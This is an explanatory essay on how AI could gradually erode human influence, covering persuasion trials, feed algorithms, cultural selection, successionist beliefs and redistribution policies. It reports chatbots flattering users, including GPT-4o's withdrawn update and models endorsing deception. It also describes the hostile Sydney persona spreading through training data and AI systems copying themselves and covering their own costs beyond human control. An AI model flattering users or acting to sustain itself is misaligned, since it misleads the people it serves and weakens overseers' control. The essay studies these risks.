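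A single conversation with a chatbot is a poor model of consulting one every day. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the shift measured just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points. With one a week, it would level off at about 50. The real effect would probably be smaller, because later conversations would repeat old arguments and people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

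These trials are good evidence that AI can influence what people support, at least for a while, but weak evidence that it can change what they ultimately care about. A person who becomes convinced that rent controls would make housing cheaper has changed her mind about how to get something she already wanted. In the 2025 trial, telling the AI to recast an issue in terms of the person's own moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The results fit Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay the same while information changes.

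### Feeds that change what people choose

Most people encounter AI's influence more through feeds than through arguments. An algorithm decides which posts and videos they see. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) that machines now affect every stage of cultural evolution by creating new ideas, carrying them between people and helping to determine which survive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) claims that algorithms that filter content also shape users' preferences. Field experiments have tested this claim on real platforms.

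Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's usual order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their opinions on issues and their feelings about the two parties hardly changed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the algorithm may have been milder than normal.

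An experiment on X suggests another reason switching an algorithm off has little effect. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched the other way didn't change much. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

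The X result is closer to what Kulveit describes than the persuasion trials are. Users chose accounts that the algorithm had first shown them, so a measure of their demand would have counted the algorithm's influence as their own preference. But the experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with, and it lasted only seven weeks, while the transmission model spans generations.

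Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. Ten days of seeing fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democracy made people feel about 2 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more such posts made them feel about 2 points colder. Outsiders could therefore soften a feed's influence with their own software, although a platform that objected could try to block it.

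### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including thumbs-up ratings, through which users had in effect asked for more flattery.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers measured these intentions soon after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether people's relationships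 suffered.

The argument from demand depends on customers leaving a product that harms them, but here they preferred the harmful version. A developer that followed its users' ratings would lose business by being more honest, unless users later noticed the damage and blamed the chatbot. Flattery probably gives people few new goals, since it works by approving of the ones they have. But it could make them slower to question a goal they had picked up from a feed or a soap opera.

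## What stops harmful ideas from spreading once human labour is not needed?

Groups have often adopted customs that made them weaker or smaller, but these customs usually lasted only as long as there were people left to practise them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that reached America in 1774, required all members to be celibate. They grew to several thousand in the nineteenth century by taking in converts and orphans. Then recruits became scarce, and only a handful of members remain, in one village in Maine. The Amish, who also live apart but have large families, now number about 400,000.

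Cultural selection is the process by which some ideas and customs spread and others die out, because of their effects or their appeal. A custom can pass from person to person because it is useful or moving, or because it exploits a weakness. Customs also affect how well the whole group does. In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, took much of the neighbouring Dinka's land. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced their success to marriage payments that tied larger groups of kin together, so the Nuer could send out more fighters. Many defeated Dinka joined the Nuer and adopted their customs.

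Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between communities has limited how much harm a culture could do. Customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This protection was far from perfect, but they think full automation would remove it.

Suppose a new religion persuades most of a country's young adults to spend their days in a trance. Today the harvest would rot, tax revenue would fall and the army would lack recruits, so the country would become weaker than its neighbours. If machines did the farming and fighting, the country's economy could grow as fast as any other while its people wasted away. Davidson disagrees with much of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls this a great point.

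Ideas might also stop needing people to preserve and spread them. *Cognition spaces* (2026) points out that for most of history ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions. This limited them to what people could understand and cared about. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that AI systems help to preserve and spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it still depended on people, who spread it because they found it entertaining.

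*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a related check, on AI systems rather than on ideas. A family of AI systems can use some of its resources to help people or use them all to make copies of itself. Even a family that depends on people may not gain from helping them, because a richer human population also benefits rival families that gave nothing. Helping is worthwhile only if people favour the systems that helped them, for example by restoring those first after a failure that hits a whole family at once. People must also judge accurately enough which systems helped, and the systems must still depend heavily enough on people to recover from such failures. Judging takes effort, and everybody shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. The model isn't based on data, but it shows that being needed may protect people less than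 it seems to.

### How strong was the check?

Historically, harmful customs seem to have disappeared slowly. Among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, women and children ate dead relatives at funerals, and this spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. At its height in the late 1950s it killed around 200 people a year. Kuru can take decades to appear, so the Fore blamed sorcery and kept the custom until Australian officials suppressed it.

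Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate that groups disappeared at rates ranging from about 2% to 31% per generation. Their surviving members usually scattered among neighbouring groups. The researchers concluded that selection between groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a new custom. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make culture change much faster, so this kind of selection would probably be too slow to help even if it still worked.

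Selection also protects a group's strength rather than its members' welfare. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for most of a thousand years, while China was one of the richest societies in the world. The practice ended within a few decades, after reformers campaigned against it and families pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the check on harmful ideas had mostly gone before AI arrived, and he calls the result cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if its driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and those that went wrong were replaced through war, famine and disease. Most have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into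 a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth now let failing cultures survive. Meanwhile, the economy doubles in under twenty years, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

Hanson worries about cultural drift in shared norms, such as those that affect how many children people have. He exempts anything that a person or firm can change alone, such as business methods, where he sees record innovation. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains that he relies on a comparison with biology, in which evolution between species matters more than evolution within one. On this comparison, merging the world's cultures is like losing most species.

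Hanson's main evidence is low birth rates. He expects population and innovation to decline until small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) take over. He says these groups have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 Amish would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years if none of their descendants changed their way of life.

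A reader commenting on Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether drift is bad at all. Most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land, yet few people today would go back. Hanson calls a custom maladaptive if it makes the people who hold it die out, which is different from making them miserable. He argues that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else it cares about.

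Hanson's account casts doubt on the paper's claim. If selection between groups has been weak for over a century, something else must have protected people, because they became much healthier and richer in that time. A likely candidate is the need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation would remove that need. It would also weaken the last check that Hanson sees, because a group that doubled in size would gain votes but hardly any wealth or military strength.

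### Instinct and spending

Davidson accepts that groups promoting anti-human ideas would no longer lose out in competition, so he relies partly on the survival instinct to put audiences off such ideas. Movements that openly ask their members to die seem to stay small. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, an American sect's settlement in Guyana, and the sect ended soon afterwards.

The survival instinct protects people much less against slow harms, such as a population shrinking because people have few children. In 2023 South Korea's birth rate was about 0.7 children per woman. If that rate continued, each generation would be roughly a third the size of the one before, and after three generations a generation would be about 4% the size of today's.

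People may also accept a small risk to get ahead. Davidson considers a group that could raise its relative status by 5% over 20 years by accepting a 1% higher chance of catastrophe afterwards. If twenty groups each made this trade, the combined added chance of catastrophe would be about 18%, and their gains in status would largely cancel out. He expects people with long, excellent lives ahead of them to refuse the trade, which is plausible if they believe the warning.

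Spending is a weaker check on harmful ideas than instinct because it works only if customers notice the harm and know which product to stop buying. Someone can cancel a subscription to an app that keeps her awake, but a society that gradually stops having children has no product to boycott.

### Would people copy those who flourish?

Davidson's most original reply is that people exploited by AI-made culture will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will visibly do well. He argues that everyone else, including later generations, will then copy the second group.

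Smoking is a reasonable test of Davidson's prediction. In 1965, fifteen years after major studies linked smoking to lung cancer, about 42% of American adults smoked. By 2022 about 12% did, and graduates had quit much faster than people with less schooling. This roughly fits the prediction. But the decline took half a century, with help from taxes, bans and health warnings, and the harm became clear only because epidemiologists counted deaths.

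Copying successful people can also spread habits that harm the group as a whole. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn a skill from the best person they can find. Learners usually end up less skilled than that person, by an average error α, but their results vary by an amount β, so a lucky few do better and the next generation learns from them. AI reduces both α and β. People can use it as a complement, taking suggestions but doing the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it produce nearly everything.

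If everyone in a group of N people learns from the same person, the model implies that the group's best skill rises each generation by about

β × (ln N + 0.58) − α

The table uses illustrative values of α = 5, β = 1 and N = 1,000. The reductions come from one of the paper's examples, in which complements cut α by 20% and β by 5%, and substitutes cut both by half.

| Use of AI | Average learner's distance below the best person | Rise in the group's best skill per generation |
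|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Complement | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.2 | 1.2 |

People who use AI as a substitute are the most skilled on average, so others copy them, and the group then improves most slowly. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, groups that started with some people using AI as a substitute were ahead at first, but groups that started with people using it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. Competition between groups could favour using AI as a complement, but only if the groups stayed largely separate. If Hanson is right that the world is merging into one culture, that separation is becoming harder to maintain.

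Davidson's argument also depends on status following success, and at present the two are linked largely through work. An employee who watches videos all night may lose his job, and his friends will notice. Similarly, Davidson says that an idea that left Elon Musk addicted to his phone wouldn't spread. But if AI systems ran Musk's companies, he could be on his phone all day without losing any money.

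Wealth could even become a misleading sign of success. Suppose two cousins each have $1 million, earning 5% a year. One spends his days in a virtual world that costs almost nothing, so he saves four-fifths of his returns. The other spends all of hers on travel, her children and dinners for her friends. After 40 years he has $4.8 million and she still has $1 million. People who judged success by wealth would copy him, even though she has the better life.

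People would no doubt find other things to admire. Many Haredi men in Israel study religious texts full-time instead of working, supported by their wives' wages and public money, and their communities give scholars the highest status. So a community can keep firm standards of success that don't depend on paid work, but its culture determines what they are. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) argues more generally that people learn from their culture whom to copy, instead of inheriting fixed rules. If that is right, AI-made culture could change what people count as flourishing, and they would then copy people who did well by the new standard.

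### The belief that AI should succeed humanity

Some people already think that AI systems should eventually replace humanity, and a few would accept human extinction. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and would carry on the human spirit. Others wanted people to merge with AI or enhance themselves.

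Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, replied that people like Sutton were playing dice with humanity's future. The belief has also taken religious form. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future, a church that aimed to worship a god based on AI.

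Nobody seems to know how common the belief is. Some people arguing online say that 5% to 10% of AI developers hold it, but they cite no survey. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on an essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry, but the article itself says only that some of them are fairly comfortable with the prospect. The symposium's organiser, Dan Faggella, told a dissenting speaker that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. That suggests the belief is rare, though it may still have a disproportionate effect if it is concentrated among people who build AI.

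Faggella argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI systems could carry the flame further and have better experiences than ours, Faggella thinks we should let them. Other defenders of succession call it prejudice to favour one species, or describe AI systems as our children, as Barnett does in his defence of peaceful disempowerment. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a commenter defends a milder version. The commenter would welcome a wonderful new kind of forest replacing some poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, and argues that succession needn't mean maximising a single quantity such as intelligence.

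In a 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that belief in AI as humanity's rightful heir might spread, whether or not it is true, because it relieves an uncomfortable conflict. People who build AI want to see themselves as good, but most have heard that their work could end in disaster. Many others are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or find it hard to reconcile the danger with their faith in progress. The belief lets builders see themselves as heroes and makes the loss seem like an achievement. Chatbots may help to spread it, because those that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy and protection, although developers usually train their models to be more modest.

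Kulveit also thinks the belief is false and dangerous. He argues that people are far from the limits of their wisdom, and that no one alive has the right to make this decision for all future generations. He says defenders tend to move from the claim that some form of succession might one day be good to the much bolder claim that whatever form happens by default will be good. Faggella's torch metaphor doesn't address the objection about consent, since most people want their own descendants to inherit the world.

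Several commenters objected that Kulveit explains his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Someone could write a similar essay arguing that fear of AI may appeal to people who enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that the belief in succession is a good case to study because it has no practical use that would explain its spread, and because hardly any philosophers endorse it. The objection is still fair, since a comforting belief can be true. His theory predicts that the conflict should be strongest among people closest to building AI. But people who admire AI are also more likely to take jobs building it, so a survey that found more believers among AI developers wouldn't prove him right.

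A simpler reason to expect the belief to spread is that people who hold it could end up richer. In one of Davidson's scenarios, people with doubts about AI start fewer companies and use less of it, so their share of wealth shrinks, while those who join in adopt ideas that justify what they do. Others would see the believers prosper and copy them, which would spread the belief.

### Kings who read Voltaire

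The commenter on Davidson's notes who discussed Voltaire thinks some eighteenth-century European rulers were sincerely convinced by writers to give up powers they could have kept. Most of the best writers in Europe at the time were commoners or minor nobles, many of them argued for limits on royal power, and kings and aristocrats read them. AI systems that wrote the most engaging books and films could persuade people to give up power in the same way.

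The same commenter thinks force mattered more. Charles I and Louis XVI lost power to armed opponents. So did Charles's son James II, who lost the throne to an invasion that Parliament's leaders had invited, and George III, who lost the American colonies in a war.

The behaviour of Voltaire's royal admirers supports the objection. Voltaire lived at the court of Frederick the Great of Prussia for nearly three years, but Frederick kept his own power intact. Catherine the Great of Russia wrote to Voltaire for years, and in the winter of 1773 she talked regularly with the philosopher Denis Diderot, who urged reforms on her. She enjoyed Diderot's company but remained an absolute ruler. Some of the French nobles who renounced their feudal privileges on the night of 4 August 1789 had long favoured reform, but peasants were burning country houses at the time, so persuasion alone may not explain the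 nobles' decision.

A king's force depended on ideas, because it consisted of people who could be persuaded. On 14 July 1789, soldiers of the French Guards joined the crowd attacking the Bastille. Hostile writing could cost Louis XVI his power without convincing him, as long as it convinced enough of the men he relied on. If machines did the soldiers' work, hostile writing would have to persuade the machines' owners or the machines themselves.

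## Which arrangements would keep people's influence?

A government could safely ignore its citizens if it relied on machines for its defense and revenue. Most proposals for preventing this start with income and ownership, because people without either can't pay for a newspaper, a lawsuit or an election campaign. Others would limit what AI systems can do without people, or protect the culture that people take in.

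### Money or machines

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main redistribution schemes by how much control each would give people over capital. They leave aside how the state would raise the money and how much.

| Scheme | What people receive | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
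| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital that the state owns | The same votes, but the state is now a shareholder too |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Shareholder votes, and dividends that don't pass through the state |
| Universal basic capital with off switches | Particular machines | The machines themselves |

All five arrangements respond to the danger that a few people will own everything. None would stop AI systems from controlling capital in practice. For example, a public fund could end up with AI managers that nobody understood.

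Philanthropy would last only if rich owners refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. A wealth fund has an advantage over a basic income if companies can move abroad, because a shareholder still receives dividends from a company that has left the country. Universal basic capital gives people their own shareholder votes, but individual investors in American companies vote only about 30% of their shares. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic state using one large block of votes might give citizens more say than millions of separate accounts.

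Citizens could use the off switches to shut down their own machines, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly as an illustration and warn of immense risks if a country did it badly. A shutdown would also take a lot of coordination to have much effect. If citizens' machines produced 30% of output and a tenth of citizens switched theirs off, output would fall by only about 3%, unless those machines included something vital, such as power stations.

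A basic income would leave people free to buy shares or a family farm if they wanted more security. Trammell and Ho give several reasons the state might hand out capital instead. People who grew up expecting to work might save too little. Widely spread ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a powerful few. And a large public fund could make investments that are closed to small savers.

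Russia's experience suggests that people sell too early. Between 1992 and 1994, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for cash or put them into funds that collapsed. A small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry, although later insider sales also helped them. Trammell and Ho suggest that some schemes might restrict sales, which would avoid part of this problem.

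The United States has had a very small version of universal basic capital since 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into American shares until the child turns 18. At a 7% return it would grow to about $3,400, which is far too little to live on.

The size of a payment matters as much as its form. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that universal basic capital and a basic income that rises with capital income are the schemes most likely to reduce inequality permanently. Suppose average income is $80,000, the state pays everyone a fixed $20,000, and average income then grows 10% a year. After 30 years, the payment would have fallen from 25% of average income to 1.4%. If prices held steady, people could still buy what they bought before, but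 they would have lost power in relative terms.

### Fifty years of Alaska's fund

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its income from mineral leases and royalties into the Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the fund's principal. APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages the fund, reported that the fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026 and had paid $3.8 billion into the state budget over the previous year.

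The yearly draw is at most 5% of the fund's average value over five years, according to APFC's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). For the year that began in July 2026, the draw is $4.0 billion, or about $6,700 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who receive the dividend. Each person got $1,000, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Most of the rest pays for public services, which these people also use. Under universal basic capital, they would have received the whole return and decided for themselves how to use it, but they would have had to pay for schools and roads through taxes.

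The governor appoints the fund's trustees, and the legislature decides how much of the draw goes to dividends. Strong public support did not make the dividend secure. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend needs a new appropriation every year even though state law has a formula for it.

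Much of the fund's money is also weakly protected. About $18 billion is in an earnings account that the legislature can spend by simple majority, and the trustees want stronger safeguards for it (APFC, 2025). In the last fiscal year, the legislature set aside none of the about $1.5 billion needed to protect the principal against inflation.

The Alaska Permanent Fund supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, and residents have paid no state income tax since 1980. The state's budget therefore depends little on what residents earn, yet the state still serves them. But it needs them to teach, police and repair things, so Alaska doesn't show whether a state would keep serving people whose work it didn't need.

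### Davidson's compulsory savings

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests a way to avoid this yearly bargaining. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new decision to redistribute each year.

The scheme would protect people's living standards better than their influence, because their savings don't grow if they spend all the interest. Suppose these savers start with half of all wealth and spend all their interest, while the other owners' wealth grows 8% a year, like the Adlers'. After 50 years, the savers would hold about 2% of all wealth. The law could make people reinvest more, but they would then have less to live on. Children born later would also need an inheritance or a new gift from the state.

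A legislature could repeal the rule under pressure from the savers themselves. Chile has required workers to save for retirement in private accounts since 1981. During the pandemic, its Congress let them withdraw part of the money three times. They took out roughly $50 billion, and many emptied their accounts.

### Taxing what machines earn

These arrangements would need funding, and it isn't obvious what to tax. A tax on AI wages would collect little if AI systems earned only their running costs. The profits would instead go to whoever owned the scarce inputs. Growiec and colleagues expect those inputs to be chips and robots, because software can be copied far more quickly than hardware can be built.

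*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the practical difficulties of taxing AI. A data centre's electricity use is easy to meter, but it is hard to separate out the share used for AI, because the same data centre may also produce ordinary search results, which supply data for training AI. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes or pass the cost on to customers. Virginia's lawmakers have nonetheless approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in stock, to start a public wealth fund. The government would not have to work out which profits came from AI, but it would still have to decide which companies to include.

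*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a ledger that splits the value of each task between workers, software, robots, data and capital. Part of the proceeds would go into a public fund, and software would not become a legal person. The split can be arbitrary, though. Suppose a surgeon and a robot can together perform an operation worth $10,000, but neither can produce any value alone. Taking away either one loses the full $10,000, so each seems to have contributed everything.

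*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) found in a simulation that taxes on companies, robots and computing largely miss the licence fees that go to foreign owners of AI, which is a further problem for countries that import it. For example, a firm might take in $120 million and pay $90 million of it in licence fees to a foreign AI developer. A 25% tax on the remaining $30 million would raise $7.5 million. A 10% levy on the licence fees would raise another $9 million, unless the developer responded by charging more.

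Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to autonomous AI systems has the same effect on inequality within a country as income going to foreigners, since none of it reaches the population. But a foreign company usually has owners and a government to negotiate with, while an AI system with no owner and a secret wallet might have no government to negotiate with either.

### Why would a state keep paying?

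Every scheme in Trammell and Ho's ordering except philanthropy needs a state that will still enforce it after citizens' work and taxes have lost their value. Universal basic capital needs courts that protect shareholders, and a basic income also needs politicians who keep renewing it.

Trammell and Ho describe one reason people might lose influence. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because factories needed literate workers in cities, and such workers could organise and strike. If that is why elites shared power, they might take it back once they no longer needed workers.

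But Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value much, such as disabled people and especially the elderly. They compare this to why rich people pay tax. If one of them cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that punish him, so each of them keeps paying. Such an arrangement could in principle go on supporting people who produce nothing.

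Pensions are weaker evidence than they look, because most pensioners used to work and most workers expect to grow old. Workers who fund pensions are therefore partly providing for themselves. After full automation, the owners who paid the taxes would have little reason to expect ever to need a basic income. Support for people with lifelong disabilities is a better precedent, since most taxpayers never expect to receive it, but it costs much less than supporting a whole population would.

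States that live on oil have turned out very differently from one another. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens generously but give them little power. Equatorial Guinea's rulers became very rich while much of the population stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and all of them still needed some human workers and soldiers, but they suggest that the institutions a state has when it stops needing its citizens' taxes matter a great deal.

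This favours setting up schemes early, and Trammell and Ho also warn that fewer options may be politically feasible later. Davidson would rather wait to work on gradual disempowerment, since people will understand it better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Waiting is reasonable for problems that leave voters' power intact, but it is riskier here because the people who most needed a remedy might no longer be able to get it passed.

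### Keeping AI systems from supporting themselves

Redistribution among people does not affect wealth that AI systems own or control. Millidge proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He would still allow AI agents that automate a business process or organise an event, but he would reserve the pursuit of long-term goals for people and require systems that people can inspect and control.

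He thinks this is feasible because companies have little reason to build an AI system that works for itself instead of for them. That is true of most companies, but an artist made Truth Terminal, and others might build such a system as an experiment or out of sympathy.

Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose each independent copy earns $150 a month, costs $100 a month to run, and needs $500 to launch another copy. It can launch one every ten months, so the population shrinks if the authorities shut down more than 10% of copies each month. If competition reduces earnings to $105, they need to shut down only about 1%. Low AI pay would make the limit easier to enforce, though a single copy with a large fortune could still launch thousands.

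No country is known to have a general ban of this kind. American state laws against AI personhood deal with legal title. Banks' duty to identify their customers makes it hard for software to open an account, but doesn't stop it from using a cryptocurrency wallet. Governments would have their own reasons to enforce a ban, since independent AI systems could threaten them too. The proposal therefore relies less than a basic income does on the state caring about its citizens, but it would leave all the wealth with a few human owners.

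People who favour AI autonomy object that a permanent ban would be unjust if some AI systems deserve freedom, and dangerous if it left them no peaceful way to pursue their goals, as Barnett argues. Davidson favours handing decisions to aligned AI, and would not hold it back once there was strong evidence of deep alignment. Until then, he would want a human to ultimately own any company that AI systems run. Millidge himself doesn't expect the limits to last forever, and hopes they will give people time to merge with AI.

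### Advisers that work for their users

Davidson relies heavily on truthful AI advisers. They could warn people about losing influence, invest for them, and represent their political interests when government becomes too complicated to follow. Such advisers would help most where people own money but AI systems decide how to use it, and wouldn't help people who have no money or vote.

Nothing guarantees that people would listen to their advisers. A commenter asks why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson concedes that advisers might also fail to warn people clearly about a future much worse than it could have been, rather than one in which everyone dies.

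Advisers also have to be loyal to the right person. Kulveit points out that a government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution, in which case officials could approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Giving every citizen their own adviser would spread that power more widely, but only if the developer couldn't secretly change what all the advisers said.

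Lawyers and many financial advisers already have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests first. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American states with different rules for people who sell annuities and found that this duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Legal scholars have proposed similar duties for technology companies, but no major jurisdiction appears to impose a general duty of loyalty on AI assistants. Such a duty would be harder to enforce for an assistant that recommends news or films, because a court can measure an investor's losses more easily than a reader's.

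### Labels and public media

Labels on AI-made content help people who want human-made culture to find it. China has required them since September 2025, as visible notices and as hidden data in the file. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to mark AI-made content in machine-readable form since August 2026, though systems already on the market got extra time. The Act also requires publishers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not text that a human editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

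It is too early to know how these laws have changed what people read or watch. Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed policy messages to about 1,600 Americans and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Most of that group believed the label, but the messages persuaded them as much as they did the others. Labels also don't show who paid for the work, so they wouldn't reveal a human owner's slant.

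Public media could give people an alternative to what rich owners or AI companies provide. Stuart Soroka and colleagues compared six countries in 2013 and found that people generally learned more about current affairs from public broadcasters than from commercial ones, especially where the broadcaster was independent and well funded. The study compared viewers in ordinary democracies, so it doesn't show whether a broadcaster would stay independent under a government that didn't need the public.

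Money from the state can also disappear quickly. In July 2025 the US Congress took back $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money closed. Community media funded by many small donors would be safer from government cuts, but only while those donors had money to give.

The media scholars Robert McChesney and John Nichols have proposed giving every American adult a $200 voucher to give to the nonprofit news organisation of their choice. The scheme would cost over $50 billion a year and give a poor reader as much influence as a billionaire over the news the vouchers fund. Billionaires could still spend their own money on news, and the scheme would depend on the state continuing to issue the vouchers.

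### Protecting adults as the law protects children

Kulveit's comparison between adults and five-year-olds suggests borrowing from laws that protect children. In many countries children can cancel most contracts, and some places restrict what companies may advertise to them. Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis estimated that the ban made affected families about 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. They compared French-speaking families with English-speaking ones, whose children still saw advertisements on channels from outside the province. This is some of the best evidence that limits on persuasion can change what people buy.

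Adults already have a few such protections. Shoppers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, which gives them time to reconsider after a sales pitch. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. This ban might cover a chatbot that talked a lonely man into giving away his savings, but probably not a thousand soap operas that slowly changed how many children people wanted, because no single soap opera does obvious harm.

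Time limits and reminders are easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. New York has required AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. A reminder might make users less absorbed in the conversation, but it may not change what they come to believe, since labeling messages as AI-generated barely reduces their persuasiveness.

These rules could work whether a few people or AI systems held the wealth, as long as somebody enforced them. But a government that no longer needed its citizens might want to persuade them itself, and would be unlikely to enforce the rules against its own chatbots. The comparison with children also leaves out parents, who make decisions for a child until she grows up. If AI systems always understood the world better than adults did, adults would never outgrow the need for protection, and whoever decided which influences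 were harmful would have great power over what adults came to want.
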